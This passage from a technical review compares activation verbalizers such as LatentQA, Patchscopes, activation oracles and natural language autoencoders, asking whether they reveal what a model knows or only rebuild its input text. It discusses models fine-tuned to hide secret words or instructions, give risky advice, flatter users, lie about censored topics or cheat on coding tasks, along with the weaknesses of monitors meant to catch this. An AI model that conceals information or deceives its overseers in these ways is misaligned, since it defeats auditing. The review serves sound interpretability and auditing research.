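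Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer might hallucinate, because nobody has a ground truth for what activations contain. They argue that it couldn't do so well on these tasks if it were hallucinating. But high accuracy only rules out answers unrelated to the subject. A verbalizer that recognises the athlete and recalls the sport from its own weights would score just as well.

### The same questions without activations

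Information counts as privileged only if prompting the model wouldn't reveal it. The facts in the original Patchscopes test don't qualify, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only those that the model produced when prompted. This filter was reasonable, since it makes little sense to search a model for facts it never learned, but it also ensures that the model can answer in the second run once it recognises the subject.

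Li and colleagues ran their text-only baseline on Llama 3.1 8B, where it tied with the trained verbalizer, and on Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral:

| Question | Llama, LatentQA | Llama, Patchscopes | Llama, text only | Ministral, LatentQA | Ministral, Patchscopes | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
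| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.38** | **0.64** | **0.61** | **0.27** | **0.68** |

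Although the averages on Llama are tied, the trained verbalizer was significantly better on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on food. The averages give the 36 food examples as much weight as the 1,344 on athletes' positions. If every example counts equally, the verbalizer leads by 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama and trails by 0.66 to 0.69 on Ministral. The small lead on Llama may come from brevity, because LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer concisely, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

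When Li and colleagues ran the released code sequentially instead of in parallel on several processors, the Patchscopes average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The higher average is still well below the text-only result, but the change shows that small differences between Patchscopes scores are unreliable.

The benchmark therefore can't show whether the answers reflect the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's. But the verbalizer is never given the text, so it must at least use the activations to identify the country or athlete.

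In another experiment that illustrates the same point, Pan and colleagues secretly instructed the target model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The user's messages were the same for every scientist, and the verbalizer received only the activations from those messages. It identified the right scientist 92% of the time. GPT-4, which read the whole visible conversation, was 18.7 percentage points less accurate, so the activations must have carried information that wasn't in the visible text. But the target model's input also included the hidden instruction, which named the scientist, so the verbalizer may simply have recovered the name.

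### Answering from rebuilt text

Li and colleagues next tested whether activations contain enough of the input for this kind of recovery. They trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to turn layer-15 activations back into the text that produced them. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions using only the rebuilt text.

LatentQA's verbalizer receives the activations of all the tokens, and the input text could be rebuilt from these almost word for word. Llama's answers from the rebuilt text averaged 0.64, the same average as its answers from the original text and those of the trained verbalizer. These questions can therefore be answered by text inversion, which means recovering the input from the target model's activations and answering from that. The verbalizer may or may not work this way.

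Rebuilding the text from a single activation, as in Patchscopes, was much harder. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was rebuilt as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the right kind of event and year but the wrong place. Even so, the best of these rebuilt texts gave an average accuracy of 0.31, three times that of Patchscopes with one insertion and not far below its 0.38 with all insertion layers. But for constellations, the rebuilt text gave only 0.05, compared with 0.28 for Patchscopes, so text recovery may not explain all of Patchscopes' accuracy.

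Individual answers sometimes suggest where the verbalizer got its information. One passage mentioned "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". When asked for the official currency, LatentQA's verbalizer named the fifty-cent coin, apparently repeating the passage. When asked for the monetary unit, it named the New Zealand dollar. When the question added that the currency must be the shekel, its answer agreed. So the wording of the question can affect the answer as much as the activations do.

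*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that answers questions by first recovering the input text. One model rebuilds the text from the activation of its last token, without seeing the question, and a separate model answers from the rebuilt text. On Llama 3.1 8B this scored 0.608, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.027 for Patchscopes, when all three had only that one activation. The questions were about the main idea or a detail of the input text, so recovering the text was the goal. The model that graded the answers also provided the reward for part of the training, which may have raised the 0.608 score.

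This design lets a person read the intermediate text. If an answer is wrong, they can see whether the rebuilt text already contained the mistake. Zhao and colleagues object that verbalizers like LatentQA's combine reading and answering in one step, which makes it hard to separate information in the activation from the verbalizer's prior knowledge.

### Invented people

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target model had learned and the verbalizer had not. They made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They then trained the target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

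- **Stereotyped:** the attributes suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- **Shuffled:** the same attributes are redistributed among the people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy:** names and attributes are all invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes zephyrball.

The target model then processed the sentence "My name is", followed by one of the names. The verbalizer received the activations and had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". The text-only baseline is an ordinary model given the sentence and the phrase. These are the results for Llama on two of the six attributes:

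| Version | Country, text only | Country, Patchscopes | Country, LatentQA | Sport, text only | Sport, Patchscopes | Sport, LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA scores 0.72 on the stereotyped version, twice the text-only score, but only 0.03 on the shuffled version, although the target model had learned about the people in the same way. For the shuffled target model, 94% of the verbalizer's answers matched the old, stereotyped countries. It evidently recovered the name and guessed a country to suit it, even though the target model had been trained on a different one. Beating the text-only baseline is therefore not enough to show privileged access, because a verbalizer can do so without conveying anything that the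 target model learned. Ministral followed the same pattern, with 1.00, 0.01 and 0.00 for LatentQA on country.

Patchscopes seems to do better on the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board games. Li and colleagues suspected that the any-layer rule raised these scores, so they had an ordinary Llama model answer each question 32 times without activations and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. The ordinary model scored 0.19 for both. For food and drink, where Patchscopes scored 0.00 and 0.01, the repeated guesses scored 0.00. The remaining gaps are small, and Li and colleagues attribute them to the ordinary model's longer answers.

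### What the zeros on fantasy facts show

The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret than the drop on the shuffled version. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned many of the fantasy facts. When prompted with a name and "is from", it gave the right country 86% of the time, and its accuracy on the other attributes ranged from 50% to 92%. Since prompting the target model reveals these facts, they weren't privileged in the strict sense. PersonaQA instead tests whether a verbalizer can report facts that the target model has learned but the verbalizer hasn't.

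But knowledge in a model's weights may not be present in its activations on a given sentence. The target model has little need to retrieve Veloria when it processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna", especially in the first 15 layers, the ones the researchers tested. If the country wasn't in those activations, even a perfect verbalizer would have scored zero. The fantasy version is also very hard because the verbalizer has never encountered the word "Veloria" and would have to construct it from the activations.

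A follow-up experiment addressed the second problem. Li and colleagues created 200 fantasy people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the target model on facts about all 200 people and the verbalizer's base model on facts about 160 of them, which taught it the vocabulary, then tested the verbalizer on the other 40. LatentQA now averaged 0.24 over the six attributes and Patchscopes 0.35. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer may need to share the target model's knowledge. However, the people in the test were still new to the verbalizer, and random guessing among ten answers would score 0.10, or far more with 32 attempts.

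They also trained a linear probe on the activations of the 160 people, and it averaged only 0.25 on the rest. A score of 0.90 would have shown that the activations contained the facts and that the verbalizer had missed them. The low score could mean that the target model's activations contain little about these attributes, or that 160 examples are too few to train a probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers. The fantasy results are therefore weak evidence that verbalizers overlook available information. The shuffled version is better evidence of a fault, because there the verbalizer gave specific answers that contradicted what the target model had learned.

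### When only the verbalizer knows the answer

Li and colleagues then reversed the roles by training the verbalizer's base model on the fantasy people and using an ordinary Llama without that training as the target model. A verbalizer that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero.

| Attribute | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.45 |
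| Drink | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.50 | 0.28 |

LatentQA's average of 0.27 is slightly higher than the 0.24 it reached when only the target model had information about the people. With so few possible answers, lucky guesses probably account for part of both averages. But even a lucky guess about Gravos Brixuna's favourite food is misleading, because it is presented as a description of a model that has no such information. Someone auditing a model could easily mistake such an answer for evidence that the model had learned a fact it was never taught.

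In one appendix experiment, the verbalizer did get information from the target model. The input text listed a person's attributes without the name and ended with "Their name is". The target model had learned the shuffled attributes and the verbalizer the stereotyped ones. With activations from the target model's last layers, the verbalizer gave part of the correct name up to 14% of the time, but never the full name. Li and colleagues explain that the target model was already about to produce the first name, and that the verbalizer, which shares most of its weights, could complete the prediction. Reading the target model's next word would have revealed the same information more easily.

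### Tests that could tell the difference

These results come from models with about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers would be more faithful. Size clearly matters for reading activations, since accuracy in Pan and colleagues' test with the 25 scientists rose from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 92% with 8 billion. But a larger verbalizer will usually also have more world knowledge, so higher accuracy on ordinary facts wouldn't show whether its answers come from the activations or from that knowledge. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains verbalizers on a much wider range of tasks and also tests them on PersonaQA.

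Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target model and the verbalizer would answer differently when given the same text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) shows why this matters in a related task, predicting from activations whether a model's answer is correct. The models usually agreed on which questions they got right, which hid any advantage of using a model's own activations over another model's. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations were consistently more useful for factual knowledge, but not for mathematics. Activations can therefore contain model-specific information that an ordinary benchmark doesn't reveal.

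Using verbalizers from another model family would also produce more disagreement, but this is difficult. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six factual questions, although it could answer most of them from the text. They acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. Zhao and colleagues had more success with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from a different family, which rebuilt text from Llama's activations about as well as Llama did.

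Another option is to keep the text the same and change only the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word. The verbalizer had been trained only on the original model. At positions where all three copies were processing identical text, it named the relevant copy's hidden word 12% to 25% of the time. Because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies, neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the different answers.

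## Activation oracles and the problem of recovered text

LatentQA's verbalizer was trained on one kind of question, about the effects of hidden instructions. In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used the same method with broader training to build what they called an activation oracle, a verbalizer meant to answer any question about any activations. In *Activation Oracles*, later an oral presentation at ICML 2026, they claim that it can recover facts fine-tuned into a model, even when the text the model is processing doesn't contain them. LatentQA's verbalizer mostly failed to do this for the people Li and colleagues had invented.

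### A million examples, mostly about nearby words

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. For the three open models, the training data had three parts:

| Kind of example | Number | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or just after those that produced the activations |
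| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example whether a review is positive or a statement true |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer LatentQA's questions about the assistant's behaviour |

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. If h is the vector that the oracle computes at a placeholder after its second layer, and v is the activation from the target model, the researchers replace h with

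h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. An oracle can therefore take in vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two activations.

Context prediction needs no hand-made labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples. But these examples, which make up six out of ten in training, teach the oracle to work out nearby words. Classification can reward the same skill, because an oracle given activations from a whole review could rebuild the review and classify the text. Karvonen and colleagues saw this risk and supplied only a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples, which makes text inversion harder but doesn't rule it out.

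### Secrets that are not in the prompt

The four main tests used fine-tuned models, although the oracles had trained only on activations from the original versions.

- **Taboo:** each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
- **User gender:** the model answers as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, but denies knowing which.
- **Side constraint:** the model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it.
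- **Risky advice:** the model has learned to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice. An auditing agent has to find out what the fine-tuning was about, using the oracle's descriptions of how the activations changed.

The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. It scored about 97% on gender. On the side constraint it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internals-based method. On risky advice it tied with a specialised method at about 2 points out of 5. That was close to the highest achievable score, because higher marks require the agent to detect broader misbehaviour, which only one of the six models showed.

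Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their best oracles do at least as well as every earlier method with access to the model's internals, and at least as well as any method on three of the four tasks. The exception is the side constraint task, where clever prompting can get the model to reveal the instruction, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

The Taboo result is the best evidence for the claim about absent facts. The secret word isn't in the prompt, so rebuilding the prompt doesn't reveal it, and the oracle has no knowledge of its own about which word a given model is hiding. The size of the advantage is less certain. An oracle trained only on hidden instructions scored 4.4% when given activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of method, and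 an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't easily tell which token is best.

### Facts about people the oracle never learned

Karvonen and colleagues also ran PersonaQA's shuffled test on their own set of 100 invented people, using facts that the target model had learned and the oracle had not.

For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the broader training made no clear difference for that model. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so random guessing among the possible answers would be right about 3% to 5% of the time.

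This partly answers the worry that verbalizers use only their own knowledge. An oracle that recovered a name and guessed attributes to match should do no better than chance on shuffled facts, and 14% is clearly better than chance. But six out of seven answers are still wrong, and some of the rise from 5% may reflect practice at answering questions in the expected form. Giving the oracle another person's activations would show how much of the 14% depends on having the right person's.

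The oracle may not be the only cause of the low score. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the facts are not robustly present in the activations. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the target models on yes-or-no questions.

PersonaQA also can't detect when an oracle infers something the target model didn't, a problem Anthropic acknowledges for its oracles. For example, an oracle might conclude from several clues in the activations that a user is Irish, although the target model never did.

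### An answer that can't be wrong

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks closer to real auditing. They mostly used reasoning models without special fine-tuning, and asked the oracles what a model was uncertain about while it worked on a problem.

Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to check. The oracle answered 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning in geometry, physics, logic and similar subjects, and the judge, Claude Opus, classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations.

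Vague answers can inflate an oracle's score because they fit almost every case and are easily marked right. Suppose an oracle gives 50 vague answers, all consistent with the transcript, and 50 specific ones, of which five are correct. A judge who accepts anything consistent with the transcript gives the oracle 55%, while a judge who also requires answers to be specific gives it 5%. The label "geography" gets an inflated score for the same reason when raters see only passages about French rivers.

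Oracles can also give wrong answers when asked for specifics. In one problem, the target model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, but the oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. An oracle that learns to avoid such mistakes by being vague may look more accurate but become less useful.

### The same words in a different context

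Even a correct and specific answer, such as uncertainty about modular arithmetic, can come from text inversion if the preceding words mention that topic. Jakkli and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the words stay the same but the target model's situation changes.

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 25 problems. One version, for example, gives a swimming pool's length as 25 metres and its width as 10 metres. The other gives only the pool's floor area, and the missing dimensions confuse the model. They took 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

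| Prompt | Words at the tested position | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The difference between the first two rows disappears in the third, once the words are the same. Without the third row, the results would suggest that the oracle can partly detect the model's confusion. The oracle gave the same answer in the first and third rows in 53 of 54 cases. It named the missing fact at most once (the post gives the count as one in one place and zero in another).

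The test has two weaknesses. The tested activations may barely contain the relevant facts, as with PersonaQA's fantasy people. A yes-or-no answer also hides small changes, because an oracle whose probability of "yes" fell from 0.9 to 0.6 would still answer yes. A low score can also mean that the oracle fails to report what the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles trained on a model that was hiding a word named it only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary oracle, although a simple classifier could still find the word inside them.

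Nearby text also helped little in two other tests. When asked which number the model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number may have been high on its list of candidates. The other test was to detect sycophancy, meaning that the model had changed its answer to suit the user. The oracle's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen sycophantic case above a randomly chosen honest one, was 0.60 at best; guessing would give 0.5. A classifier trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, which probably inflated its score.

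### Why the model wrote "Wait"

Reasoning models often stop, write "Wait" and change course. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 of these changes from arithmetic problems, choosing ones where the reason wasn't obvious from the preceding text. About 10% of the oracle's answers gave the reason correctly and specifically. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the text alone, about 5% remained.

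That filter is strict, because the oracle may have found the reason in the activations even when a text reader can find it too. The 5% therefore counts only the answers that the text can't easily explain, but for an auditor, those are the answers that justify using an oracle.

The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to introduce a different mistake, but kept the tested words the same. The oracle changed its answer correctly in eight cases, gave the same answer in five and changed to a wrong one in two. In one of the successes, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the other digits.

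In all eight successes, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tested words. The oracle must have used the activations, because the words it was asked about had not changed. But it recovered only text that anyone with the transcript could read. A test that shows only that the oracle uses activations therefore doesn't rule out text inversion, in which the oracle conveys nothing beyond the text.

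### Censored topics

An oracle can also answer without using the activations. Jakkli and colleagues had earlier found that Qwen3 models know facts about topics censored in China but lie about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle that could report this hidden knowledge would be very useful to an auditor. The researchers asked it about three topics, with and without activations, and asked the same questions of an ordinary Qwen model that read the conversation. The table shows how many of the three answers detected the censorship.

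| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary model with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle did at least as well without activations as with them on every topic. Nine answers per method are too few to show that activations made it worse, but a correct answer here isn't evidence that the oracle got the information from the activations. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the censored facts. Its training also seems to have made it less likely to withhold them than the model under study.

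This is the simplest form of the explainer prior, and it is easy to control for. In the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues recommend also running every such evaluation without activations, and including tasks on which text inversion can't help.

### Where the oracles beat a text reader

The oracles did better when given a list of possible answers. Asked to choose among four reasons for a change of course, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens. The test had just 15 questions, so the oracles got ten right and the language model got seven. Multiple choice solves the problem of vagueness, because every option is specific and guessing has a known success rate of 25%.

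In the most striking success, the researchers steered the target model by adding a "pirate" direction to its activations. At a low strength, the target model's reply to a question about its day looked almost normal, and a language model reading the reply detected no change, but the oracle described the target model as contemplating the mysteries of the sea. The target model started to talk like a pirate only at higher strengths.

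Text inversion of the visible reply can't explain this result, but the result may help explain why the oracles did so well in the original tests. Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in a constant direction, much as steering does, and an oracle that easily detects such a shift would do well on models fine-tuned to keep one secret. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data to reduce this effect, and they acknowledge that their test models are simpler than realistic ones.

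The designers defend the heavy use of text recovery in training. They argue that an oracle with access to the text could predict the next words by continuing it, and would never have to learn to read activations. They deliberately hide the text to make an easy task hard enough to teach that skill. One of them also calls this something of a trick and isn't sure how much further it can take the method. The defence is reasonable for training, but it doesn't solve the problem of scoring, because an oracle that has learned to recover text will also do so in a test unless the test makes that useless.

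### AObench

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both the training and the tests. They suspect that LatentQA's questions encourage vagueness and guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answers. To replace those questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also supplied activations from five layers at once, trained on text the target model had written, and injected the activations more strongly.

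Their test suite, AObench, includes versions of the tests that the earlier oracles failed. One test supplies the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. Others check whether an answer is specific, whether it invents details and whether it gets the subject of the problem completely wrong.

The average score, adjusted so that guessing gives 0, rose from 0.244 with the original training to 0.435 with all the changes. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205 on the same kind of scale, so vagueness remains common. More specific answers at first led to more recorded hallucinations, because they contained more claims that the judge could find wrong. Allowing for this, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains marginal in capability but substantial in ease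 of use. They also warn that language models are unreliable judges of open-ended answers.

They dispute part of the earlier criticism. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question, which keeps accuracy near 50% even if their probabilities carry information. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. But Jakkli and colleagues had also reported AUCs, none above 0.60, so the tendency to answer "no" can't fully explain their low scores. The two groups' test sets may differ in difficulty.

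The oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. When asked why a model changes course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match an ordinary model reading the full text, and it scored higher than that model with 50. However, 50 activations also give the oracle more text to recover, and the ordinary model had no training on such questions.

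A fairer control would be a model trained on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the text-trained model performed about as well as the oracle. They consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it held up, researchers could still use oracles to learn what a particular activation contains, but oracles would be no better at monitoring a model than the text-trained model.

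Repeated sampling can make individual answers more trustworthy. On Taboo, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time with one activation. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) also found that repeated samples and choices among fixed answers gave useful confidence estimates, while oracles' stated confidence was barely informative. But agreement doesn't show where an answer came from. An oracle whose own weights already contain facts about Tiananmen will probably give the same answer every time, and so might one that outputs 10 for every arithmetic problem.

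The more recent *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared ways of detecting whether Qwen3.6-27B had misbehaved, for example by lying under pressure or cheating on a coding task. Across five tests, the oracle's average AUC was 0.796, slightly below the 0.828 of a different model that read only the transcript. That model was also more capable, which may account for the difference. Qwen itself scored highest, at 0.907, after being trained to answer questions about its own behaviour with access to both the transcript and its own computations. Two larger outside models trained on the same questions reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this gap as evidence that access to the internals helps, but both outside models also scored below the untrained transcript reader and may simply have been poor at the task.

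## Reconstruction scores for natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles are trained on questions with known answers, so someone first has to find facts that the activations should contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that needs no such answers. The method trains a verbalizer to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so no human or model has to judge the text.

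### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a short text takes the place of the list of feature strengths. Its two parts both start as copies of the target model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model processes a passage, and the researchers save its activation h for one token, at a layer in the middle or later part of the model. They scale it to length 1.
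2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation made up of a few short snippets.
3. The second model, called the reconstructor, gets only this explanation and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² trains both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to make it smaller. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward for explanations that lead to a smaller distance.

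The method needs a supervised start, because an untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages up to some token and list what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. In the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this style. The explanations therefore begin as imitations of Claude's guesses about the passage, a form of explainer prior.

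The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many activations. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if the average squared distance from the activations is 0.60 for h̄ and 0.15 for the reconstructor's outputs, the FVE is 0.75. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report FVEs of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

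The paper states that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation, and that training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. In early experiments without the initial supervised training, some runs ended in garbled text even though the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

### What the last 12 tokens can do

An FVE of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a text-only baseline. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides one for Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Much of a good score may therefore come from conveying the last few words of the passage.

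Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA can't copy its input, because the explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer. But a verbalizer doesn't need to copy the whole passage if 12 tokens are enough to get most of the score.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a different control, giving a released reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B either the explanation or the input text itself. On a related scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the explanation scored 0.84 and the input text 0.27. The reconstructor was trained only on explanations, though, so this is a less fair test of the input text than Bazzani and Mossing's baseline, which was trained on the raw text, even if it seems to favour the explanations.

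### Anthropic's own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five kinds of question with known answers. One was whether a mark in a list of multiple-choice questions points to the right options or the wrong ones. For all three Claude models they studied, accuracy rose along with the FVE, but some gains were small. On text classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% after the supervised start to a final 86%. That NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, yet did best on four of the five tests. The FVE is therefore a doubtful way to compare NLAs for different models.

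Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. They therefore use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other, mainly to track changes during training.

They also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this loss didn't grow during training. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but that also removes information openly stated in the text.

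The results for truth were worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and compared the claims with the passages. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or details. One explanation of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text doesn't mention. The frequency of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, and the writing got steadily worse.

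More encouragingly, removing a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim increased the error more if the claim was related to the passage. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims. They put more trust in claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, which were more often true.

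### Trademark or copyright

The main objection to reconstruction scores is that a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, if someone at a party calls a dentist "the lawyer by the window", the other guests can still tell who is meant.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, he treated the verbalizer's explanation as the true account and compared it with up to eight competing accounts. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the test selected the account whose vector had the smallest angle to the real activation.

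The true explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model alter one, two or four claims in the true explanation while keeping almost all of the wording. The true explanation scored higher than these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With one altered claim, the figure was 60.2%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so this result may be due to chance.

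In one conversation, the rival changed "trademark" to "copyright" and nothing else. The average effect of such changes is tiny. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance at angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, and the reconstructor misses the real activation by about 22 degrees to begin with. Denamganaï's averages then imply roughly these changes in error:

| Change to the explanation | Added angle | Increase in squared distance |
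|---|---|---|
| One claim falsified | 0.06° | 0.5% |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° | 17% |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86° | 320% |

Rewording an explanation while keeping it true therefore worsens the reconstruction score far more than making it false with few changes in wording. Still, the median rewrite worsened the score only 2.1% as much as substituting the explanation of another conversation. Denamganaï concludes that the low win rate doesn't come from a private vocabulary that the other model failed to imitate.

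He says the test favors the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human auditor never sees. But the angle may be a poor way to use the reconstructor's output. In another of his experiments, a small trained classifier distinguished original explanations from superficially altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the angle. He hasn't yet tried the classifier on the falsified accounts.

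A more serious problem is the assumption that the original explanation is true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model judged that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of them. If that holds for Denamganaï's conversations, many of his edits replaced one false claim with another, so the original could not have scored higher for being true. His experiment still shows that changing a claim hardly affects the score, but it is weaker evidence about whether true claims score higher than false ones.

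The altered claims were also all about the conversation itself, so someone reading the transcript could probably pick the true account without any activations. Denamganaï hasn't run that control or tested claims about the model's plans or intentions.

### Flipping claims one at a time

Dingeto had used a similar method on many more claims in July 2026, but he measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim rather than which account scores best. A language model changed one claim in an explanation to a false alternative, and the original claim counted as grounded if the score then fell by more than a set threshold.

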